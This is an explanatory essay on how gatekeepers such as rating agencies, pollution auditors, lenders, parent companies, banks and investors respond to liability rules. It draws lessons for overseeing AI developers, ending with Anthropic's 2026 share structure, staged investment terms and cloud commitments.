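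Before 2008, banks turned risky home loans into highly rated securities by having some investors take losses before others. Suppose a bank pools $1bn of mortgages and the holders of 20% of the securities absorb the first losses. The other investors lose nothing unless the pool loses more than $200m. If lenders recover half the value of each failed loan, more than 40% of the loans by value would have to fail for that to happen. Rating agencies thought this very unlikely, partly because their models gave too little weight to the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once.

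Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A, its top rating, between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies held that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" (quoted in Americans for Financial Reform's 2022 letter to the SEC).

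Bad models alone could explain these numbers, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that conflicts of interest also mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that assessed the same kind of complex debt security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

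Mortgage securities also gave issuers more power over the agencies than ordinary corporate bonds did. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States from public accounts, whether or not the company paid, so a company could not suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. The data on a mortgage pool were private, so a bank could withhold them from a strict agency and take the deal to a more lenient one. A 2007 presentation inside Moody's included the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

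### When a third agency entered the market

Many policymakers hoped that more competition would make the agencies more careful. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, a smaller rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. They used these differences to examine how Moody's and S&P changed their ratings between 1995 and 2006.

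Credit ratings became more generous where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in its share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step higher rating for about one company in five. Adding controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics reduced this to one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which had the most to gain from a better rating.

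Ratings also explained less of the difference in what borrowers paid, and they predicted default less well. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn found almost no relation between Fitch's market share and the demand for credit, and other financial data predicted default as well in industries where Fitch was strong as in others. These results suggest that Fitch didn't simply expand where companies were doing well or were hard to assess. Their preferred explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could protect by staying honest. But a later article, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015), found no relation between Fitch's share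 and ratings using a different correction for unobserved differences between industries.

The effect of competition may also depend on the market. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurers in which a second rating agency's arrival made ratings more informative. They did not examine mortgage securities. The evidence gives little reason to expect that competition alone will make gatekeepers stricter, though it does not establish that competition always corrupts them.

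### The 2010 refusal

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to expose rating agencies to liability. American securities law makes experts liable for false statements in an offering document if they agreed to be named in it, unless they can prove a due diligence defence. An SEC rule had exempted the main rating agencies, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, repealed the exemption with immediate effect.

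S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS responded by refusing to let issuers use their ratings in these documents. According to Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010), they said they would keep publishing ratings but would not give consent until they understood the liability. Another SEC rule required the documents for asset-backed securities, which bundle loans such as mortgages, to disclose any rating the sale depended on. Issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, so new public sales of these securities stopped. Ford's lending arm had to pull a sale of securities backed by car loans, as American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reported.

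The SEC gave way within a day. On 22 July, its staff announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010) that issuers could leave ratings out of the documents for six months. The agencies still refused in November, and the staff extended the relief indefinitely. According to Hamilton (2011), the Massachusetts attorney general objected that the SEC had other options, such as recognising new agencies that would accept liability. The relief was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform and others asked the SEC to end it.

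The sums involved make the agencies' refusal easy to understand. At the prices S&P published in 2008 for corporate issuers, rating a $1bn bond would earn about $425,000, while liability as an expert could run to a large part of the $1bn. Refusing also lost the agencies little revenue, because they could still sell ratings for use outside the offering documents. The SEC was in a weaker position because its own rules had made the agencies' cooperation necessary and all the large agencies refused together.

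### Ratings under the threat of lawsuits

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did take effect, making it easier to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate, and easier for the SEC to punish one. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings from 2006 to mid-2010 with those from the two years after the Act. If liability made agencies investigate better, their ratings should have become more accurate. But an agency could also protect itself by lowering its ratings across the board, because investors sue over ratings that were too high and hardly ever over ratings that were too low.

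The study found further signs that agencies marked bonds down after the Act. After accounting for other differences, the odds that a bond had a risky grade were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a risky grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% afterwards. The effects were strongest where Fitch had a small market share, which fits the idea that Moody's and S&P were protecting their reputations where those reputations earned them the most.

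The false-warning measure is crude, since most companies with risky grades survive the next year even when the grade is right. The comparison period also includes the financial crisis. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, found that downgrades moved prices most during the crisis, so the effect would probably have shrunk somewhat afterwards anyway. They compared the years after Dodd-Frank with the years before the crisis and found a partly opposite result. Downgrades of non-financial companies lowered bond prices by 0.70% before the crisis and by 1.10% after the Act. For banks and other financial companies, which are harder to assess, the effect shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%.

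*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments were higher and more stable after the Act. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. Together, the studies suggest that liability helps most where a gatekeeper can find the truth with reasonable effort. Where it can't, a one-sided penalty may just make the gatekeeper cautious, which can hurt its clients.

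### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

All these studies have to separate the effect of a rule from everything else that changed at the time. Duflo and colleagues largely avoided this problem by running an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

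The system had formal safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and could disqualify those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half for a reformed system, which lasted two years and changed four things:

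- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, the fund paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to those of the engineers.

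Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they would look suspicious.

| Share of smoke readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
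|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed group, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

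Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports changed behaviour only where plants expected punishment, which matches how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was slightly over.

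A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers doubted that some of the other changes would work alone. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or pass it back to the plant. They also warned that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer.

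### Predictions for AI, and where the comparison breaks down

The Gujarat results suggest that if an AI developer chose and paid the firm that checked its safety tests, many reports would fall just inside the limit that would trigger a delay. A regulator that read only those reports might think the checks were working. The regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself and punish the failures it found.

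Raising the penalty for approving a dangerous model would probably make checkers object more often, though not always for better reasons. That might be acceptable, because a needless delay usually does far less harm than a catastrophe. But if objections became routine, developers and officials could start to take them less seriously, as bond investors may have done with downgrades after Dodd-Frank. If the law required a certificate that only a few firms could issue, those firms could all refuse to issue it, and the government would have to choose between suspending the rule and stopping the industry.

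These predictions apply less directly to investors. An investor pays the developer, so the developer cannot threaten to withhold a fee. The investor's conflict of interest comes from owning part of the developer, whose value may rise if it releases a model sooner. Paying gatekeepers centrally would not remove this conflict.

Like an auditor, a cloud provider can lose a customer by being strict, but it has less reason to be strict for the sake of its reputation. Auditors sell credibility, and Andersen's clients left within months once investors stopped trusting its audits. The computing power a cloud provider sells works just as well if the provider has ignored a customer's broken safety promise.

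Auditors also have professional standards to apply and an accepted right to see the client's books. Investors and cloud providers have only the access their contracts give them, and they have no equivalent of accounting rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. They would also be hard to assign at random. A regulator could assign a safety tester by lottery, but it could hardly choose a developer's shareholders that way or move its computing to a different provider every year.

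## What happened when lenders, parent companies and banks were made responsible?

A bank influences a factory it lends to by setting terms for the loan or refusing to renew it, but it isn't hired to certify the factory. AI investors and cloud providers are in much the same position, because a developer needs their money and computing power but doesn't need them to assess its safety tests.

A lender also has its own money at risk, so it may check a borrower even when the law doesn't require it. Reviewing *The New Gatekeepers* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Kristin Hickman gives the example of banks watching borrowers for illegal activity that could reduce the value of their collateral, the property a bank can take if the borrower doesn't repay. Hickman adds that there is little evidence on whether large companies police their business partners effectively when the law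 requires it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from American pollution law. Congress and the Supreme Court reduced the liability of lenders and parent companies in the late 1990s, and economists measured how much their borrowers and subsidiaries polluted afterwards.

### Lenders and polluted land

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after buried chemicals forced residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, to leave their homes. The law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge the owners and operators of a polluted site for cleaning it up, even if they took reasonable care. A company that caused a small part of the pollution may have to pay for the whole cleanup. The average cleanup cost $30m in 1995, according to *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021).

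Congress exempted lenders that held a site only as security for a loan, as long as they did not participate in managing it. It did not define participation, so the courts had to decide what counted.

The leading case concerned Fleet Factors, a finance company that had lent money to a Georgia cloth printer, with its factory as collateral. The printer went bankrupt and closed, and Fleet hired contractors to auction the equipment and clear out what did not sell. In 1984, EPA inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the factory. The agency spent nearly $400,000 on the cleanup and sued Fleet, among others.

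In 1990, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled that a lender could be liable if its role in a borrower's finances allowed it to influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if it had not used that influence. The judges hoped that lenders would, in effect, become gatekeepers by investigating a borrower's waste treatment before lending and insisting on acceptable standards as a condition of further support.

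Many lenders avoided the risk by refusing loans. In an American Bankers Association survey from around that time, about 63% of community banks said they had rejected loan applications because of possible environmental liability, and about 46% had stopped lending to whole types of business. The association was lobbying for an exemption, so it had a reason to emphasise these refusals.

Another appeals court ruled later in 1990 that the power to intervene did not by itself make a lender liable. The EPA tried to settle the question with a rule in 1992, but a court struck it down two years later because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress then wrote part of the rule into a statute, as WilmerHale's *Limits on Lender and Fiduciary Liability* explains. President Clinton signed it in September 1996 as part of a spending bill that, according to Buzbee (1996), ran to several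 thousand pages.

Under the 1996 Act, a lender is no longer liable merely because it could influence a borrower. It loses its exemption if it takes control of the borrower's environmental compliance or manages the site day to day. But it may inspect the site, put environmental conditions in the loan contract and enforce them. The exemption applies only to parts of two federal statutes, and Shearman & Sterling (1996) warned lenders that states could still impose stricter rules.

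Economists disagreed about how such an exemption would affect pollution. It could make loans cheaper, so that borrowers could afford cleaner equipment, but lenders would also have less reason to insist on that equipment. Bellon tested this by comparing facilities in the three states under the *Fleet Factors* ruling with facilities elsewhere in the United States, before and after the Act.

Pollution at the average facility in the three states rose by 13.7% relative to the others, and the facilities became 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. They also made 37% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and wages did not measurably change, and employment rose by about 2%.

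Smokestack emissions, which Superfund did not cover, did not change either. This makes it less likely that a general economic trend in the three states caused the increase. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, companies close to bankruptcy and chemicals more likely to lead to a costly cleanup, where a worried lender would have focused. But Bellon lacked good data on individual loans, so the study infers the lenders' influence from these patterns.

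If the effects of removing liability also hold in reverse, *Fleet Factors* had kept pollution down but also led to slightly fewer jobs. The refused loans were a side effect, but they did not noticeably reduce production at the facilities studied. Such a comparison might miss businesses that never opened because no bank would lend to them.

### When getting involved creates the liability

A lender that is liable only if it takes control has a reason not to intervene in a problem it could fix. Suppose a bank has lent $5m to a factory with a 10% chance of a spill. A spill would cost $30m to clean up and would bankrupt the factory, so the bank would lose its loan. If the bank took charge of the factory's waste, the chance of a spill would fall to 4%, but the bank would be liable for the cleanup if one happened.

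| When the bank is liable for the cleanup | Expected loss if it stays out | Expected loss if it takes charge |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.5m | $0.2m |
| Only if it takes charge | $0.5m | $1.4m |
| Whenever it could take charge | $3.5m | $1.4m |

Taking charge would save $1.8m in expected cleanup costs. The bank will take charge under the broad rule, because it is liable either way. It may also do so if it has complete immunity, provided the work costs less than the $0.3m it expects to save on its loan. But the bank will not take charge if doing so is what makes it liable.

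The broad rule also has a problem, because the bank can refuse to lend. Even if it takes charge, it expects to lose $1.4m, probably more than it would earn on a $5m loan. It could also lend on terms that gave it less influence and therefore less liability.

The 1996 Act partly avoids this by letting a lender inspect and set conditions without becoming liable. But a lender that finds something wrong also faces no liability if it does nothing, so its only remaining incentive to act is to protect its loan.

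An AI investor would face a similar choice if the law made it liable for exercising control over a developer's safety decisions. It might give up the rights that would make it a useful gatekeeper, such as the right to inspect safety tests or block a release.

### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

If a subsidiary causes harm it cannot pay for, its parent company usually loses no more than it has invested. Courts make exceptions for fraud and other abuses of the corporate form. Under Superfund, a parent could also be liable as an operator of the subsidiary's site, but until 1998 the appeals courts disagreed about when this applied. Some held a parent liable if it was able to control the subsidiary, and others only if it actually did. The rest held parents liable only under the exceptions that already existed in ordinary company law.

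The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a chemical plant in Michigan. It ruled unanimously that a parent is liable as an operator only if it helps run the polluting facility, for example by having one of its own employees direct the plant's operations. A parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget, monitor its performance and set its general policies without becoming liable.

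The ruling changed little where courts already protected parent companies, but it gave them new protection elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. They studied EPA data on plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, about half of them in areas where the ruling strengthened the parent's protection. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so differences between companies or industries could not easily explain the results.

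Toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants in the five years after the ruling, relative to the others. The affected plants made fewer process changes to reduce pollution, but they did not produce more. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay for the cleanup.

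Investors seem to have valued the protection. Shares of parent companies with relatively high exposure to the case gained about 1% more than expected around the time of the Supreme Court hearing.

The lender and parent studies found similar effects:

| Change after liability weakened | Lenders (Bellon) | Parent companies (Akey and Appel) |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution covered by Superfund | Up 13.7% | Up 5% to 9% |
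| Process changes to reduce pollution | Down 37% | Down 15% to 17% |
| Output | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Employment | Up 2% | No measurable change |

The studies are not fully independent. The three states where lenders lost most of their liability in 1996 were also among those where parent companies gained protection in 1998, so each study's results may include some of the effect of the other legal change. Plants also report their own emissions to the EPA, although Akey and Appel cite audits that found the figures fairly accurate.

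The parent companies in the study held at least half of a subsidiary's voting shares, which few investors in AI developers do. But lenders have no votes and usually know less about a borrower than a parent knows about its subsidiary, yet borrowers polluted more when their lenders had less to lose. A partner without votes may therefore be able to influence a developer through contract terms, at least while the developer cannot easily get the money elsewhere.

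### Banks and laundered money

Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through accounts or businesses to hide where they came from. Governments have given banks a more detailed set of gatekeeping duties against it than lenders or parents ever had under Superfund. In the United States, a bank has to do four things:

1. Identify customers. The bank collects and verifies a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identity number. If the customer is a company, the bank may also have to find out who owns or controls it.
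2. Monitor accounts. The bank works out what activity to expect, and its software flags payments that do not fit. Staff then review the alerts.
3. Report suspicions. If the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a payment involves crime, it sends a report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), usually within 30 days. It may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.
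4. Refuse some business. The bank must turn away customers it cannot identify and block payments to people under sanctions. In other cases, it can usually decide for itself whether to keep a customer it has reported.

A bank cannot escape these duties by ignoring its customers' transactions, because failing to monitor is itself a violation. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3.1bn. Over six years, it had left $18.3tn of transactions out of its automated monitoring, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670m through its accounts. Prosecutors said the bank had held down its compliance budget even as its business grew. The break-even rule predicts this behaviour when a bank expects penalties to cost less than the checks.

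Stricter penalties can also make banks' reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report a payment that turns out to be laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent one. As the fine rises, the bank reports less and less suspicious payments, until investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

A higher fine can lead a bank to report so many payments that investigators catch less crime. Suppose a bank has 10,000 unusual payments, of which 100 are criminal, and investigators have time to check 500. If the bank reports only the 500 most suspicious and 80 of those are criminal, the investigators will find 80. If a higher fine makes it report 5,000 payments, including 98 of the criminal ones, and the investigators check 500 at random, they will find about 10.

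Takáts found that American data from around 2001, when Congress strengthened the rules after the September 11 attacks, fit this prediction. Reports increased while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason to leave out weak suspicions.

American banks filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial businesses together filed 4.6 million. In a 2018 study of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports.

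That figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% had used reports from financial institutions in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The estimate covers reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicions. The reporting system helps investigators, but it could probably help them as much with fewer reports.

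These duties also seem to keep criminal money out of banks. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, examined stricter rules that Colombia introduced in 2008. Bank deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests the rules worked. But banks that had relied on those deposits lent less in other areas, and small companies that borrowed from them cut investment and jobs.

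Other honest customers have lost service because of de-risking, in which a bank drops a whole class of customers to avoid checking each one. The Charity & Security Network reported in 2017 that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had had problems with banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in the year to 2022, up from 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures from the Financial Conduct Authority. Banks close accounts for many reasons, so money-laundering rules may explain only part of the increase.

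Banks have also cut back on business with each other. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of banks making international payments on behalf of foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. They withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. This may have reduced money laundering, but it also made payments harder for honest people in those countries.

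The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking identified profitability as the main reason banks drop customers. A small money-transfer business may earn a bank a few thousand dollars a year but cost more than that to check, even if it is honest. A cloud provider might drop small customers for the same reason.

Interconnected, a technology blog that supports applying know-your-customer duties to cloud providers, counts only a handful of providers that matter for AI, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. A regulator could read reports from so few companies more carefully than FinCEN can read the millions it receives. But if the regulator penalized companies only for failing to report, they could still report excessively, as Takáts describes.

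### Private equity owners who knew

Private equity firms buy companies, usually take seats on their boards, and try to sell them at a profit within several years. Some of these firms have paid to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for public money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an owner cannot escape liability just by avoiding the facts.

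In 2019, the private equity firm Riordan, Lewis & Haden and a pharmacy it controlled agreed to pay about $21m. The pharmacy had allegedly paid kickbacks to marketers who generated prescriptions for expensive pain creams, then billed the prescriptions to the health programme for military families. According to the government, the firm knew about the kickbacks and helped fund them.

H.I.G. Capital agreed to pay almost $20m in 2021 over a chain of mental health clinics in Massachusetts. The state alleged that the clinics had let unlicensed and unsupervised staff treat patients, and that H.I.G. knew this through its representatives on the board but did not correct it. The payment was small for a firm that then managed more than $40bn, but it was several times the $4m that the clinic company had paid in an earlier settlement.

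The case of Ancor Holdings, also from 2021, shows how an investor's own checks can create liability. Ancor examined a medical testing company before investing in it and, according to the government, learned that the company was giving doctors kickbacks. It invested anyway, the kickbacks continued, and it later paid $1.8m. Investigating less would also be risky for an investor because of how the law defines knowledge. It would have been safer for Ancor to stop the kickbacks or not invest.

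A 2025 settlement offers a closer parallel to a developer's safety obligations. Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft engines, and its owner Gallant Capital Partners agreed to pay $1.75m over failures to meet cybersecurity requirements in an Air Force contract. The government alleged that they had let a software company in Egypt have files it was not authorised to see. Gallant could be liable without an accident or theft, because the claim concerned the failure to meet the requirements. The government gave the companies credit for disclosing the problem themselves.

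These settlements recovered public money and give other owners a reason to act on what they know. But they are not evidence that owners have become more careful, because nobody can tell from a settlement how many violations other firms prevented. The settlements also involved majority owners or firms with management agreements, which had more control than a typical investor in an AI developer.

### The investors in FTX

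The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken about $8bn of customers' money. Its investors included some of the best-known venture capital firms. Sequoia Capital lost about $214m, and Temasek, an investment company owned by the Singapore government, lost $275m.

Temasek said it had spent about eight months investigating FTX before investing, and it later cut the pay of the staff responsible. The investment firm Paradigm put $278m into FTX despite concerns that one of its co-founders later described at Bankman-Fried's trial. The co-founder testified that FTX lacked a proper board and that Bankman-Fried had resisted giving investors seats on one.

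FTX customers began suing the investors within months. In February 2023, customers represented by the law firm Robbins Geller sued Sequoia, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm, alleging that the investors had misled people into using the exchange to increase the value of their investments (Robbins Geller, 2023). Another suit followed in August against Temasek, SoftBank, Sequoia and others. The South China Morning Post's *Crypto investors sue Asian venture capital firms aiding and abetting FTX* reported the customers' argument that, because the investors claimed to have done proper due diligence, they must have known about the fraud or been reckless not to. This argument would be harder to make against an investor that had made no such claim.

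The federal courts combined these suits with others against FTX's celebrity promoters, lawyers and auditors. In May 2025, the judge dismissed 12 of the 14 claims against the promoters, including every claim of conspiracy or aiding and abetting, according to a later filing by Fenwick & West (2025), one of FTX's law firms. The customers had not adequately alleged that the promoters knew about the fraud. Negligence or recklessness was not enough, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tom Brady, Larry David, Gisele Bundchen and Other Celebrities Partially Let Off* (2025). Claims that the promoters had helped to sell unregistered securities survived. The ruling did not decide the claims against the venture firms, but the aiding and abetting claims among them face the same difficulty.

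By May 2026, 18 defendants had agreed to settle. The list in The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026) includes Bankman-Fried and other insiders, 11 promoters, the law firm Fenwick & West and the auditor Prager Metis, but no venture firm. Fenwick agreed to pay $54m and denied knowing about the fraud. The litigation was still running in August, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL 3076 Transfer Order* (2026) dealt with a dispute over adding another case.

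The customers' losses are also in dispute. FTX's bankruptcy plan promised to repay them in full with 9% interest, and by May 2025 almost all had received 120% of their claims. But the plan valued their cryptocurrency at the low prices of November 2022, and customers argue they lost the later rise in its value.

The venture firms that invested in FTX had their own money at stake and still missed the fraud. Sequoia told its investors that the fund holding most of its FTX investment had lost $150m, less than 3% of the fund's capital, and had about $7.5bn in gains. A venture fund expects some of its companies to fail and can lose only what it put into each. A loss of that size gives it little reason to pay for a deeper investigation, or to give up a promising investment because the founder won't accept a proper board.

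## What do investors and cloud partners control, and what do they stand to lose?

Amazon and Google have far more at stake in Anthropic than Sequoia had in FTX. They own more than a quarter of its shares, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least $231bn of computing power from them. Developers usually keep the terms of such partnerships private, but Anthropic had to disclose many of its own before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its first prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October and revised it several times before the sale.

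### Shares without votes

The cover of the October filing by Anthropic describes five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company organised by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
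| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Shareholders elect the remaining directors in a general vote, which the founders' company can win alone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Strategic partners have no similar power and cannot choose any directors.

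Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N shares, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161bn and Google's about $147bn. Even if every Class N share could vote, Amazon would have only about 7% of the general votes, because the founders' company would keep its 50.1%.

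A partner can sell its shares in protest. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so the buyer would gain votes that the partner never had. A large sale might lower the share price, but Anthropic would keep the money the partner had already invested.

Amazon also holds convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. They can convert only while Amazon owns no more than 12% of Anthropic. Some converted at the offering even though Amazon ended up with 14.6%, so the contract must measure ownership differently from the prospectus. Converting the rest would have raised Amazon's stake to 23.6%, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Google has a similar cap of 14.99%. Each company can waive its cap, and Amazon chose not to. A higher stake would have given Amazon a larger share of the profits but still no votes.

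### What the remaining money depends on

An investor can refuse only money it has not yet paid. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes two agreements from spring 2026 that released money in stages:

- Google bought about $10bn of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20bn more by December 2030. That money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. Google can defer the part tied to revenue.
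- Amazon bought about $5bn of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $15bn more. It pays in instalments of $5bn as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

Google then bought $10bn of shares alongside the public offering, which reduced the amount it still had to provide. That probably left about $25bn that the two companies could still withhold.

Anthropic could manage without the money that Amazon and Google could still refuse to provide. It had $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares, which raised about $93.5bn before costs, nearly all of it for the company. Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26bn of shares in a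 private sale at the same price. Anthropic therefore had roughly ten times as much money as Amazon and Google could still refuse, although it also had $69.8bn of commitments due within a year.

None of the conditions that Zinner describes ties payment to safety, whether through a safety test, a release decision or compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. If anything, they reward speed, because a developer that delayed a release might miss a revenue target, and Google could then defer its payment. The effect is probably small for now, because Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets.

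Anthropic's agreements could contain a safety clause that the public cannot see. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its first filing and redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, including Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones. American securities rules let a company redact a term only if it treats the term as confidential and considers it immaterial, so Anthropic would have had to decide that a redacted safety clause did not matter to investors. A safety clause could also be in the cloud contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are not in Rijo's list of exhibits, though the list does include financing agreements and a chip lease.

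One of the exhibits shows how a partner could respond to a breach without cutting off support. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42bn towards rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The loans carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Broadcom makes them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". On $10bn of loans, the higher rate would add $400m a year. A lender could likewise charge a higher rate after a developer missed a required safety test. That would be a weaker sanction than refusing to lend, but the lender would earn money by imposing it.

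### Computing power that Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic's contracts with the three largest cloud providers are take-or-pay commitments, so it owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. As Anthropic revised its prospectus, the minimum for Google rose from $114.5bn in the first version to $121.3bn a week later, and the minimum for Microsoft rose from $44.9bn to $47.2bn in the final version.

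| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Microsoft | $47.2bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, or for any part of the capacity it fails to deliver |

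These minimums make the providers' income more secure but don't give the providers power over safety. A provider would need a contractual right to stop its service if Anthropic skipped a safety test. Without that right, stopping would probably be a breach, and if it continued, Anthropic could end the contract and stop paying the minimum.

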